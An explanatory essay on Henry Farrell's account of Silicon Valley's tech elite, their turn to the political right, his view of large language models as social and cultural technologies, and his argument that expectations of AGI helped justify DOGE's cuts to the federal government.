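# Henry Farrell on Silicon Valley's political economy, tech elites and AI power

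## Who is Henry Farrell, and how does he approach Silicon Valley?

Henry Farrell is a political scientist who holds a chair in international affairs at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. He writes about how the leaders and funders of the American technology industry think, what they want from government, and what their control of artificial intelligence (AI) may mean for everyone else. Some of these founders and investors, and writers close to them, have aligned themselves with the American right, many of them with Donald Trump. Commentators call them the Tech right. In 2025 the best known of them, Elon Musk, led a project to cut and remake the federal government. Farrell follows these events in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, and in longer essays and academic papers.

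Farrell studied international business and security before writing about Silicon Valley. His first book was about trust between firms, and his second, written with the political scientist Abraham Newman, was about the dispute between Europe and the United States over privacy and security. In *About & CV*, Farrell says he taught at Toronto and George Washington University, co-founded the academic blog Crooked Timber, and edited The Monkey Cage, a political science blog at the Washington Post, from 2019 to 2022. He has long thought aloud in public, and he does the same in the newsletter.

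Farrell does much of his work with collaborators. He studies economic coercion with Newman. With Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, he works on what AI models are and how they fit among older institutions. In 2024 he and Marion Fourcade, an economic sociologist, wrote an essay on what language models may do to human rituals. Fourcade also studies how rankings and reputation confer power within a profession, and Farrell pays the same kind of attention to status in Silicon Valley.

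### Power over networks

Farrell and Newman became known for the idea of weaponized interdependence, which means using control over shared networks, such as payment systems, to coerce those who depend on them. They set it out in a 2019 article and expanded it in the book *Underground Empire*.

Their central example is the clearing of dollar payments, which Farrell explained in an interview that the economist Paul Krugman (2025) recorded on 22 July 2025. When a Japanese exporter sells something to a buyer in Iceland, the payment goes from krónur into dollars and then into yen, because hardly anyone wants to exchange the two currencies directly. Though the money may be in dollars only for a moment, it passes through institutions that the United States regulates. Every international bank needs access to dollars, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials learned to exploit this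 dependence. They could make foreign banks enforce American sanctions, including banks in countries that had imposed none of their own.

The weapon loses force with use. Farrell and Newman warned in 2019 that each use gives others a reason to build around it. After American officials shut Iran out of the dollar system, it built a costly and awkward shadow payments system that kept its economy alive. Russia found workarounds too, and Farrell recalled that by the end of the Biden administration, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen spoke of imposing friction, whereas others had predicted a death blow. Farrell and Newman's latest essay on the theme, written with Yeling Tan for the November/December 2026 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, is about governments that, according to Farrell's summary in *Public Writing*, once ignored such chokepoints and now see little else.

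This theory was about states, and it treated banks and technology companies mainly as the means by which governments act. Farrell now regards that as a mistake. He told Krugman that he and Newman had "underemphasized" the autonomy of private firms, having more or less assumed that companies would do what governments told them to. He changed his mind because of the closeness between the second Trump administration and much of the technology industry. When Trump toured the Gulf states with a group of chief executives, Farrell could not tell where the companies' interests ended and the national interest began.

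The concession matters because, if firms have purposes of their own rather than merely carrying out orders, an analyst needs to know who runs them and what those people believe.

### The elite and the workforce

Farrell studies Silicon Valley's tech elite, the small group of founders and investors whose wealth and platforms give them unusual influence, rather than the several hundred thousand people the name can also cover. In the interview, he imagined this elite as 30 or 50 people who share the same group chats and are responsible for a substantial part of what happens in the economy. He thinks social scientists are badly prepared to study such a group because their tools suit markets and mass opinion, where individual quirks tend to cancel out. In a circle this small, a personal slight may have large consequences. He suggested borrowing from research on authoritarian regimes, where scholars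 are used to inferring what happens in private.

Farrell said the values of most people who work in the industry "have probably not shifted that much", though he offered no figures. He also attributes some of the leaders' discontent to their employees, because founders who expected to rule their companies faced staff who objected to military contracts and other decisions.

In February 2017, the political scientists Neil Malhotra and David Broockman and the journalist Greg Ferenstein surveyed Silicon Valley elites drawn from a commercial database. Malhotra explained in Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023) that they hoped to use the elites' views on current political disputes to predict whether this group would try to change a party from within or leave it. Farrell calls the results "the only good data" on the question. As he summarises them, the respondents were socially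 liberal, hostile to unions and fairly open to redistribution. Because the survey dates from 2017, it cannot show how many of the elite have changed their minds since, or why. Farrell has to infer the causes of the rightward turn from public statements and glimpses of private conversations, and has compared himself to a cosmologist inferring dark matter.

In *Silicon Valley is an aristocratic culture*, Farrell argues that investors believe they can recognise a good founder by personal qualities as well as technical skill. Newcomers who hope to join the elite therefore have reason to read the books that successful founders admire, or at least to seem to have read them. If he is right, the opinions of a few dozen people can spread well beyond their own circle without anyone having to be persuaded by argument.

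### Models as social technologies

These founders and investors also own or finance the leading AI systems, and Farrell disagrees with much of the industry about what it is making. Many of its leaders expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all mental tasks. The debate is then about how such a machine would behave. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), a four-page essay in the journal Science, Farrell, Shalizi, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans reject that starting point.

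Their argument begins with how people have always learned from others they never meet, through language, writing, print and lately internet search. Their term for these is cultural technologies. People also need to coordinate with strangers, which they do through social technologies such as markets, bureaucracies and elections. These are systematic ways of organising relations among people, and they work in part by discarding information. The price of a loaf of bread reduces everything about wheat, wages, ovens and appetites to one number, and a shopper can act on it without knowing the rest. Such a summary is "lossy", meaning that nobody can reconstruct the original from it, and what it omits may matter. Before 2008, for example, central banks set policy using a handful of variables and paid little attention to housing, where trouble was building.

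On this view, a large language model belongs to the same family. Its developers take a huge amount of human writing and use it to estimate how likely one sequence of words is to follow another. The result is a lossy summary of that writing, which users can rework at will, turning an ornate passage into plain language or a simple argument into metaphor. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers whom companies hired to rate the model's answers. On his website, Shalizi (2025) described language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

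The cultural half of the theory comes mainly from Gopnik. With Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, she had compared language models, which have only the text that others produced, with children, who learn how the world works by experimenting. Farrell credits her in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, an August 2025 newsletter post, and traces the social half to Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and the study of organisations. Simon held that individual minds can solve only small problems unaided, and that people build institutions to handle larger ones.

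How people classify AI models affects which political questions they ask about them. If a model is an agent in the making, the urgent questions are what goals it will have and whether anyone can restrain it. Farrell and colleagues instead ask of AI what people ask of a market: who wrote its rules, who benefits and who loses. Those who produce information want it distributed cheaply, while those who distribute it want to obtain it cheaply. This conflict is as old as publishing, but large models sharpen it because they draw on nearly all available writing at once and belong to a few companies, which may therefore be able to "skim the benefits of efficiency at the expense of others". Earlier technologies eventually acquired restraints, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banking, but only because people organised and fought for them.

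The essay contains no experiment, and its two main claims are not equally secure. The authors grant that an artificial system could in principle become an intelligent agent, but they deny that large models are on the way to it, even with more data and computing power. They were judging the models of early 2025, so later progress is direct evidence for or against this claim. The questions about ownership do not depend on it, since a machine that could act for itself would still have an owner, at least at first, and probably a more powerful one. But if capable agents did exist, the suggestion that attention to AGI is a distraction would fail, because one would have to ask what the system is liable to do as well as who controls it.

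### DOGE, from founding to audit

Farrell's interest in these ideas became more pressing in 2025 because he thinks expectations of AGI helped to justify the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE).

Trump founded DOGE on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, through Executive Order 14158, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025). He renamed an existing unit, the United States Digital Service, as the United States DOGE Service instead of creating a new department. He placed it in the Executive Office of the President and set up within it a temporary organisation that was to close on 4 July 2026. Every agency head had thirty days to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically including an engineer and a lawyer. Agency heads also had to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified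 records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. The order's stated purpose was to modernise federal technology, and it does not set a savings target or mention Musk.

Musk nevertheless led the cost-cutting from January until he stepped down in May 2025, as Mion (2026) reported in the Fox Business article *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*. DOGE first aimed to save $2 trillion and later halved that target.

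When DOGE ended depends on what one counts as DOGE. Reuters' *Exclusive-DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter* (2025) reported on 23 November 2025 that Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office, had confirmed that the body was gone. Fortune (2025) noted the same day that its senior people had taken posts elsewhere in government. In December two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that the work was continuing, and Kupor had by then clarified his remark. The temporary organisation legally ended on 4 July 2026, but under the order its closure ended nothing else, and the rules on access to agency records had no expiry date.

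By the end, DOGE claimed to have saved $215 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the public list of cancelled contracts, grants and leases behind such claims. GAO's *DOGE WALL OF RECEIPTS* (2026), published on 6 August, found that DOGE had overstated its savings on leases by more than $80 million, a small fraction of the $215 billion. Its more damaging finding was that DOGE had not clearly shown how it arrived at its figures for contracts. *DOGE took credit for savings that never happened, watchdog finds* (Robles, 2026) reported that some of the savings had never occurred and that others were impossible to substantiate.

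### How firmly Farrell makes his claims

Farrell publishes academic articles, essays and newsletter posts, and a reader who treats a newsletter post as a research finding will misjudge him. His list of writings in *Archive* separates academic articles from essays and interviews. His academic pieces on AI are the Science essay and "AI as Governance", a 2025 article in the Annual Review of Political Science. These two pieces state his position on social technology most carefully, although both are works of argument and synthesis.

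Farrell makes his case about the Silicon Valley right mainly in a long essay, "No Exit Opportunities", which the journal American Affairs published in August 2024. He announced it in a short newsletter post, *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, where he corrected two small errors and explained that he had finished the essay before the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz came out for Trump. He also wrote that he hoped to move a few people on the right toward a better version of their own politics, so he had kept the tone milder than some critics of the industry would like. Later essays, such as "Reining in Our Tech God-Emperors" in the journal Democracy in April 2025, discuss the danger to democratic politics.

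Farrell's ordinary posts are more tentative, and he usually says so. He calls his account of Silicon Valley's book culture "handwavey", and he wrote it partly in the hope that better-informed people would correct him. When he compared rival theories of language models, he told readers to "discount accordingly for bias" because one of the theories was his. John Ganz, in Unpopular Front's *Big Tech's Class War Politics*, quotes a late 2024 post in which Farrell introduces his explanation of the industry's move to the right as "My hypothesis". Eight months later, he still described the available explanations to Krugman as plausible speculation.

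## Why does Farrell think part of the tech elite moved right?

Democrats have received 70 to 80 percent of Silicon Valley's political donations since 2000, according to RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025), which also says the writer Richard Hanania apparently coined the term "tech right" in 2023. During the 2024 campaign, The New York Review of Books counted only about a dozen senior industry figures, besides Musk, who had publicly backed Trump. A good explanation has to account for why some people moved right and why so few did.

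### A founding story that failed

Farrell's account starts well before Trump. In his conversation with Krugman, he said that Silicon Valley had long contained a strong right-wing faction, and he credited the scholar Becca Lewis with documenting it. An article in The Guardian describes how technologists of the 1990s raged against the "PC police" and how a chief executive attacked a Black civil rights leader who wanted the industry to diversify its workforce. Farrell recalls in the newsletter post *Silicon Valley and the Second American Century* that the early chip companies depended on Pentagon money. But their own political aims were modest, and they first went to Washington to fight capital gains taxes.

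This faction stayed in the background because the industry had a more appealing way to justify itself. Until about 2016, its leaders believed that connecting people would spread liberal democracy and that dictatorships, eventually including China's, would fall. A founder could build a very profitable network and feel that he was serving the same cause as a Democratic president. Then Trump won, and many liberals blamed social media algorithms. The old story stopped being believable, and the coalition based on it began to break up. Some leaders looked for another justification, and right-wing ideas offered one. Farrell's example is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom he knew slightly online. In 2020 and 2021, Farrell watched him absorb the ideas of 1950s and 1960s writers on communism and the managerial state.

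Farrell takes the theory behind this sequence from Mark Blyth, a political economist who studies the role of ideas in economic crises. Farrell set it out in the late-2024 post that John Ganz quotes at length in Unpopular Front. While institutions are stable, people know roughly what their interests are and who shares them. In a crisis, they still want to prosper but can no longer tell which policies or allies will help them, and old coalitions dissolve. Writers who already have a diagnosis then have a chance to persuade them. If enough powerful people accept the diagnosis, they use it to decide what to want and whom to join, and so help to bring about the order it describes.

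Farrell thinks two such crises happened at the same time. Democrats lost their decades-old neoliberal faith in markets, and the California tech industry lost its faith in connection, which Kevin Munger calls the "Palo Alto Consensus". Progressives and founders could get along while both beliefs lasted, but afterward each side formed new coalitions that had much less in common with each other.

The theory explains why founders who had tolerated Democratic positions on unions for years might suddenly stop, and why some of them then took up such odd ideas. It explains less well why these particular people moved right, since everyone in the industry lived through both crises and most did not change their politics.

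### Grievances at the top

The other mechanisms Farrell described to Krugman apply mostly to people at the top, so they partly fill this gap. He called them "plausible speculations" and did not rank them.

One reason is hostility to antitrust. In *Zero to One*, written with Blake Masters, the investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel advises founders to seek monopoly and avoid competition. Lina Khan, who became chair of the Federal Trade Commission in 2021 and pursued the large platforms, was a direct threat to people who thought this way. Still, disliking antitrust was not enough by itself to move someone to Trump. Reid Hoffman, whom Farrell considers a moderate Democrat, also wanted an end to Khan's approach and said so during Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, but he did not change parties.

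Resentment at challenges to their authority may have mattered more. Farrell thinks founders took their employees' protests as a violation of the natural order, in which the founder has the vision and everyone else carries it out. In the New York Times interview *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms*, Andreessen complained to the columnist Ross Douthat that "the kids turned on capitalism in a very fundamental way" and came out as some version of radical Marxists. He and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, also complained on podcasts that the Biden officials who met them were too junior.

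In private group chats, such complaints could reinforce one another. Farrell draws on research in social psychology and political science, where the loose consensus is that it is hard to make people believe something plainly false but easy to make them keep quiet when they think the majority disagrees. If that happened in the chats, some people who seemed to agree were only keeping quiet, and they could speak up once they sensed that the majority had shifted. In *How liberals lost tech* (McGillis 2026), the technology writer Jasmine Sun reports "a sense of embarrassment and a sense of retreat" among investors of Andreessen's type after a year of Trump's second term, which hints at such a change.

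He also attributes the shift partly to boredom. Men who have made a fortune and see themselves as heroes remaking the world do not want to spend their days on administration, and a political movement that promises to overturn everything offers them something new to conquer. Farrell compares them to Paul Atreides in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, who conquers a galactic empire in the first book and then has to govern it.

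### The dream of exit

In *No Exit Opportunities*, his 2024 essay for American Affairs, Farrell argues that the new ideas took the form they did because the industry turned its business model into a political philosophy. The essay begins with Ross Ulbricht, who ran the Silk Road drug market and, in 2012, a book club for its users on the anarchist libertarian Murray Rothbard. Ulbricht believed that voluntary exchange could replace the state. Within months he was trying to have a vendor murdered for threatening to publish customers' names. He was operating outside the law and could not call the police, so he turned to what he believed was organised crime. Probably nobody died, since the affair seems to have started as a scam.

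The more respectable version came from Balaji Srinivasan, an entrepreneur whom Andreessen's firm went on to hire. In a 2013 speech at Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, he borrowed the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between voice, which means complaining about an organisation you dislike, and exit, which means leaving it. Srinivasan said Silicon Valley had grown by exit, because engineers with good ideas left their employers and founded their own firms. He argued that it should now exit from Washington's rules as well.

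By 2022, after several years of worsening relations with the press and the Democrats, Srinivasan had a much larger plan. His book *The Network State* describes communities that form online around a single moral idea, run on cryptocurrency technology and eventually win diplomatic recognition. Each has a founder, and members who dislike the rules can leave for another community. In 2023, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* listed "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among its enemies.

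Farrell thinks these people are sincere, and that their sincerity is part of the problem. He cites the cognitive psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who have shown how easily people construct arguments whose flaws they cannot see. A cryptocurrency investor who concludes that cryptocurrency will free mankind has little reason to look for flaws in his argument, and his friends have little reason to point them out. Farrell's own objection, which he takes from the philosopher Ernest Gellner, is that people can join and leave groups freely only where the state is strong enough to stop those groups from coercing them and civil society is strong enough to restrain the state. Someone who escapes government altogether therefore loses the conditions that made it possible to leave a group freely.

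This argument is in tension with the one from Blyth. In the essay, business interests shape ideas, whereas in the later post ideas shape how people understand their interests. Farrell had called the essay the "more reductive" account when he compared it with a cultural explanation in his post on Silicon Valley's aristocratic culture. The essay's argument and the one from Blyth can be combined if a crisis leaves people unsure of their interests and they adopt ideas favorable to the business they already know. But the combined theory would be hard to disprove, because it allows influence in both directions.

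### From novels to a canon

Many of the ideas came from fiction. Farrell traced one line of influence for Krugman, starting with *Snow Crash*, Neal Stephenson's novel about a world in which governments have largely collapsed. In 1997 James Davidson and William Rees-Mogg published *The Sovereign Individual*, which Farrell regards as more or less the same vision with some economics and sociology added. They predicted that talented people would use cyberspace to escape democracies and their taxes. Thiel wrote the preface to the 2020 reissue, and Srinivasan's network state is a later variation. Thiel's preface is documented, but the link from *Snow Crash* to *The Sovereign Individual* is Farrell's own interpretation.

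He widened the argument in *Silicon Valley's Reading List Reveals Its Political Ambitions*, a Bloomberg essay from February 2025 that he later reprinted in Programmable Mutter. In August 2024 the conservative writer Tanner Greer asked what belonged to the industry's "vague tech canon", and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, replied with 43 sources that he thought covered its influential ideas. Much of the list is business advice, but it also includes rationalist websites, science fiction, biographies of men such as Theodore Roosevelt and Robert Moses, who pushed through opposition to remake their surroundings, and a biography of Musk. Farrell argues that a reader formed by these books will see entrepreneurs as the heirs of great statesmen and regulators as the people in their way. He presents DOGE as the latest attempt to act on that view.

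One book on the list, the anthropologist James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, should have made such readers hesitate. It attacks governments for forcing simple plans on complicated societies. Scott's target was the planner's habit of mind, which Farrell finds just as strong in Musk, but many in the industry read the book as a case against government. That so many admirers missed this suggests they already held their politics when they read it, which weakens any claim that the canon gave them those politics. Farrell concedes that nobody knows which of the books Musk has read.

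Farrell's most recent essay on the theme is *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?* (Farrell and Wang, 2026), published in the Financial Times on 8 August and written with Dan Wang, who writes about China and technology. They argue that founders like to picture themselves in the confident space adventures of Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, but have come to resemble the characters of Philip K. Dick, whose novels are full of deranged tycoons and unstable realities. In *The Three Stigmata of Palmer Eldritch*, for example, a magnate sells a drug that traps its users in worlds that revolve around him. The essay is criticism and offers no new evidence about how anyone's politics changed, but it puts less emphasis on what powerful men read and more on how constant attention from admirers and enemies affects their judgement.

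### A divided right

When these men moved right, they ended up alongside people who wanted nearly the opposite of what they did. In *The reactionary right is not a monolith* (2025), Farrell describes two poles, and progress towards the goal of one sets back the other. Integralists, many of them traditional Catholics, want law and government to rest on a shared Christian idea of the common good. The accelerationists of Silicon Valley want innovation freed from nearly all restraint, even if it tears existing society apart.

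Vice President J.D. Vance, a former venture capitalist, belongs to both camps. In March 2025 he tried to reconcile them at a summit that Andreessen's firm had organised, according to NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism*. Vance argued that innovation makes workers more productive and so gives them dignity. He added that globalisation was a common enemy, because cheap foreign labour had hurt workers and made innovators lazy.

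Farrell accepts neither argument. He replies that the industry's main business for two decades has been replacing workers, and that AI companies cannot justify their valuations unless they replace a great many more. Technology founders do not oppose globalisation either. In the 2017 survey, 87 percent of them supported free trade agreements and 56 percent wanted more immigration. Farrell did not predict that the coalition would collapse, since earlier conservative coalitions held together for decades despite similar strains. But the strains persisted. That summer, according to City Journal, Vance brought up a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules on a comedian's podcast and said that he "could kinda go both ways on this".

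McGillis thinks this picture of an awkward alliance is incomplete. He argues that Andreessen and Horowitz may have tolerated populism in the hope of deregulation, but that Thiel is hostile to established institutions as such, and that technologists like him want populism for its own sake. If McGillis is right, one of the divisions is within the tech right itself.

### What founders believed in 2017

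The best check on this account is that survey, which *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) describes in full. The researchers questioned nearly 700 founders and leaders of technology companies that had together raised more than $19.6 billion. Most were millionaires. For comparison, they also surveyed more than 1,100 political donors, wealthy members of the public, and Stanford undergraduates.

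On redistribution, trade and social issues, the founders were typically at least as liberal as Democratic donors, but on regulation they resembled Republican donors. They were not libertarians in the usual sense. According to *Rewriting the Californian Ideology*, a 2025 American Affairs essay that draws on the same study, only 24 percent of the founders wanted a hands-off government, compared with 44 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans among the public. But 82 percent of the founders thought it was too hard to fire workers.

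Broockman and colleagues trace this mixture to predispositions, meaning values that people carry through adult life. They tested the idea by comparing the Stanford students. The computer science students shared many of the founders' views before they had companies to protect, while the biology students did not. Financial interest could not fully explain the pattern, and neither could age, background or where people lived.

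The survey shows that hostility to unions and regulation was widespread while most founders still backed Democrats. Repeating the survey might not reveal a later shift at the top, because it covers hundreds of founders, and the few dozen people in the group chats Farrell describes could change their views completely without changing the averages much. By 2023, Malhotra suspected that the elite had moved right on newer issues such as Covid restrictions and racial equity, but wrote on Crooked Timber that he had no survey evidence for it.

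The theory behind the survey also poses a problem for Farrell. If predispositions last, founders could have left the Democrats without changing their views, just because the party began to regulate them. *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* similarly argues that the industry had never fully agreed with the Democrats, so talk of a "rightward shift" misdescribes what happened. But founders with fixed views in favour of trade and immigration had strong reasons to avoid Trump. Stable preferences therefore better explain why founders might leave the Democrats than why some embraced the Republicans so enthusiastically.

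### Rival explanations

Many liberals blame their own side for the shift. According to Unpopular Front, the commentators Matt Yglesias and Noah Smith argue that left-wing critics drove away old friends in Silicon Valley by constantly attacking them. Farrell does not dispute the events, and his own essay lists the hostile journalism after 2017 and Khan's appointment. But he thinks the Democrats and the industry both changed because a shared outlook broke down, not that the Democrats' change caused the industry's. The timing gives him some support, since McGillis points out that Thiel was writing of a "broken generational compact" in January 2020, a year before Biden took office. The liberal account fits Andreessen and Horowitz better, though part of the evidence is Andreessen's own testimony, and he has reason to say he was pushed into changing sides.

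A simpler theory is that the industry wanted to avoid regulation. In *Enshittification and the Bitterness of Billionaire Bros*, Krugman doubts that Biden-era rules would have reduced profits much and notes that they were weaker than Europe's, but he grants that companies were right to expect more regulation. Fear of future rules could therefore have pushed a purely self-interested investor to the right. It does not explain the manifestos or the complaints about junior officials, which look more like injured pride.

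Ganz accepts that there was a crisis but thinks Farrell leaves out class. He argues that a fraction of the industry's owners set out to break the power of the professionals and managers who work for them, after white-collar unions, socialist politics and office protests had made those employees look dangerous. He sees Musk's purchase of Twitter as the model, in which the owner dismisses the managerial layer, automates what he can and decides what people see. Unlike Farrell's account of bruised authority, this gives the founders' anger at their staff a purpose, and it explains why they might welcome AI as a substitute for educated labour. However, Ganz calls his analysis "back-of-the-napkin", and, like Farrell's theory, it is hard to square with the fact that founders overwhelmingly wanted weaker unions in 2017, when most of them were Democrats, and with Ganz's own observation that most of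 the industry was still loyal to the party after the 2024 election.

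## How does Farrell connect belief in AGI to DOGE?

In his first accounts of DOGE, Farrell wrote about its methods and only a little about AGI. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after Trump founded DOGE, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly gave its representatives access to the federal government's payment system. A senior career official had already resigned after a standoff. Five days later, in the Lawfare article *Elon Musk Weaponizes the Government* (2025), Farrell and Newman argued that Musk was doing to the government what the government had long done to foreign banks.

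One part of the payment system reportedly handled $4.7 trillion in 2024. Whoever controls it can see where federal money goes and may be able to stop it, so contractors and charities that live on that money would depend on that person's goodwill. Farrell and Newman saw a similar chokepoint at the Office of Personnel Management. DOGE staff had reportedly locked senior officials out of its computer systems and emailed two million federal workers an offer of long paid leave if they quit. Farrell and Newman compared this with Uber, which can message all its drivers at once while the drivers cannot easily talk to one another.

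Reports conflicted about how much control DOGE had. The Treasury told a senator that Musk's people could only read the payment system, but Wired and Talking Points Memo reported that they could rewrite its code. Farrell and Newman doubted that a few engineers with little experience of government could soon turn its ageing software into a tool of coercion, and thought accidents were more likely. They wrote that the time to panic would be when the engineers stopped caring about bureaucracy because they expected AGI by 2027.

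Farrell's other account of the method appeared that spring in Programmable Mutter, and he discussed it in May on the Techdirt podcast episode *Blitzscaling For Tyrants* (2025). "Blitzscaling", a term from a business book by Reid Hoffman and Chris Yeh, means growing so fast that competitors cannot respond, and accepting the waste and mistakes that result. Farrell found that much of DOGE's approach matched the book's advice, including its use of a small team insulated from the organisation it means to change and its preference for data over people, who are slow to hire and hard to manage. DOGE also shares the contempt for regulation that Uber and PayPal showed as they grew, though this does not come from the book.

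This strategy works for investors because, as Catherine Bracy explains in *World Eaters*, a venture fund can lose nine companies out of ten if the tenth dominates its market. A country has only one government, so it can't offset a failure in the same way. Hoffman himself objected to DOGE on these grounds, citing the accidental firing of nuclear safety inspectors. The public administration scholar Don Moynihan called Farrell's case compelling in *What DOGE gets wrong about tech and government*, though he put more of the blame on an ideological failure to see what government is for.

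Farrell was more worried about the method working. Companies built for scale avoid reviewing individual cases because each review takes somebody's time. He cites an Amazon delivery driver who found a nail in her tyre and took her packages back to the depot, as the company had asked. The rating algorithm lowered her score for abandoning the route. A government that wanted to deport millions of people would have the same reason to skip hearings, and Palantir, a data company with long experience of government work, was a far more competent helper than DOGE.

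Both accounts could be true even if no one at DOGE believed in AGI. But people who already see employees as a limit on growth would find it convenient to believe that machines will soon replace those workers.

### From AGI to dismissals

In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, a 2025 newsletter post, Farrell argues that upheavals such as DOGE "follow naturally from the AGI-prepper framework". "AGI-prepper" is his term for someone who thinks policy should assume that AGI will arrive early. He quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, who forecast that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. Farrell asks why, if they are right, the government should keep expensive agencies to fund human scientists.

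A year later he and Shalizi filled in the reasoning in "AI as Social Technology", a paper that Farrell introduced to his readers in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*. The argument they attribute to DOGE's intellectual supporters runs roughly as follows:

1. A bureaucracy exists to carry out the leader's orders, and it fails when officials distort or resist them.
2. AGI will soon carry out those orders better than officials can.
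3. The government can therefore get rid of most of its expert staff.

The conclusion depends on the first premise, which is about politics, not AI. Ben Buchanan, the top AI adviser in the Biden White House, also believed that something like AGI was close, as he explained on The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, but the administration did not respond by emptying the agencies. So "follow naturally" is too strong. An AGI-prepper who thinks officials also answer to Congress, the courts and the public has no reason to welcome DOGE.

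The argument also does not explain why staff should be dismissed before machines can do their work. Even someone confident that AGI would arrive within a year could wait for it, since people have to do the work until then. A commenter on Programmable Mutter compared DOGE to ripping out traffic lights in 2016 because self-driving cars were supposedly a year away. To justify dismissals in early 2025, one would have to think that the interim did not matter or that the staff were doing harm.

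### One conversation and some essays

Farrell's most direct evidence is a conversation he had with someone close to DOGE after Trump had announced it but before it properly got going. Farrell told this person that tearing out the government's capacity to make decisions would weaken America abroad. He paraphrases the reply as "so what? We'll have AGI by late 2026." In the later paper, he and Shalizi add that, according to this person, the government would then have to eliminate most of the positions anyway.

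The story shows that the argument was circulating around DOGE before the cuts began. But the speaker is anonymous and had no formal role, and nothing in the story indicates that Musk or anyone else with authority acted on the idea. The speaker may also have offered the argument just as a convenient reply to an awkward question.

The published writings are weaker evidence of a connection between belief in AGI and DOGE than they first appear. Farrell and Shalizi point to Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, who wrote the essay *DOGEmaxing* (2025) for the Foundation for American Innovation. Hammond welcomed DOGE as the fulfilment of a plan he had sketched in 2015, in which software would "eat the state" and private platforms would take over some of its functions. The essay's opening argument relies on ordinary information technology, with Uber and Estonia as models, and doesn't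 depend on AGI. Hammond also rejected the old conservative strategy of starving the government of money, because sabotaged services can make government bigger. He wanted to improve core services first, which is hard to reconcile with much of what DOGE did.

They also cite Dean Ball, who later drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *Where We Are Headed* (2025), Ball wrote that a chief executive's orders lose fidelity at each layer of management, and that AI agents would remove much of this loss. Leaders would say "jump" and perhaps millions of agents would ask "how high?" He noted that the technology was arriving just as Republicans were advancing the theory of a "unitary executive", under which the president has complete control of the executive branch, and that such control might be "more possible than anyone ever imagined" by the end of Trump's term.

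This passage contains both the first and second premises, so Farrell and Shalizi have good reason to quote it. However, most of the essay is about companies. Ball strongly doubted that fully automated jobs would come in the next few years, and he was not sure that firms run this way would be better. In September 2025 he wrote in *How I Approach AI Policy* that he would not be at all surprised if truly transformative systems came much later than he expected. A person with those views has little reason to dismiss experts in advance. Both essays appeared after DOGE had begun, so they could have justified it but not prompted it.

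Reporting on DOGE itself gives Farrell more support. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier on Security, 2025) cites an official who had been tracking the team and told the Washington Post that its ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines". Haskins and Elliott reported in *A DOGE Recruiter Is Staffing a Project to Deploy AI Agents* that Anthony Jancso, one of DOGE's earliest known recruiters, was hiring for a project to have AI do the work of tens of thousands of federal employees. He advertised it to a group of former Palantir staff, and some replied with clown emojis.

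This makes it fairly certain that people in and around DOGE wanted to automate government work on a large scale. It does not show that they expected AGI, since a manager can replace clerks with today's software. Asia Times' *Ready or not, AI government is already here* reports that the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's property and purchasing, intends to automate a million hours of work a year, having cut nearly 40 percent of its staff since October 2024. That is roughly a year's work for 500 full-time employees, a substantial project but one the agency can attempt without AGI.

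Farrell accepts that belief in AGI was one of the many causes of DOGE. He writes that he would be "startled" to learn that Russell Vought, the budget director who had long wanted to cut back the administrative state, had been reading the internet manifestos that influenced some technologists. Two months into the project, Feeney (2025) found both supporters and opponents unsure whether it was meant to balance the budget, free business from regulation, make government efficient or punish Trump's enemies.

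His wording has nevertheless grown stronger. In 2025 he wrote that claims about AGI were "plausibly among the justifying reasons" for DOGE. By 2026 he and Shalizi wrote that such speculation "helped inspire" it. The evidence supports the earlier wording better. At least one person near the project saw AGI as a reason not to worry about losing experts, but it is unknown whether DOGE would have kept any of them without that belief.

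### What orders leave out

Farrell and Shalizi think the argument misunderstands what a bureaucracy does, regardless of who believed it. They begin with what they call a coarse-graining, a simplified representation of something complex that keeps some features and discards the rest. The term covers the lossy summaries that the Science essay described, and the new paper focuses on who gains and who loses from what those summaries discard.

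Their best example comes from the historian William Cronon's account of grain trading in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting every load. Suppose the top grade allows up to 2 percent dirt. A farmer whose wheat has 1 percent gets the top price, and one whose wheat has 3 percent gets a lower price. The owner of the grain elevator, where the wheat is stored, mixes equal amounts of the two. The mixture has 2 percent dirt, so he sells all of it at the top price and keeps the difference. He can profit without anyone lying about the wheat, because the grades leave out the exact amount of dirt and he controls the mixing. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the rules looked purely technical.

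An AI system that sorts benefit claims or job applicants would also put people into categories, and its internal categories may have no names. People disadvantaged by them could find it harder than the farmers did to explain what had happened.

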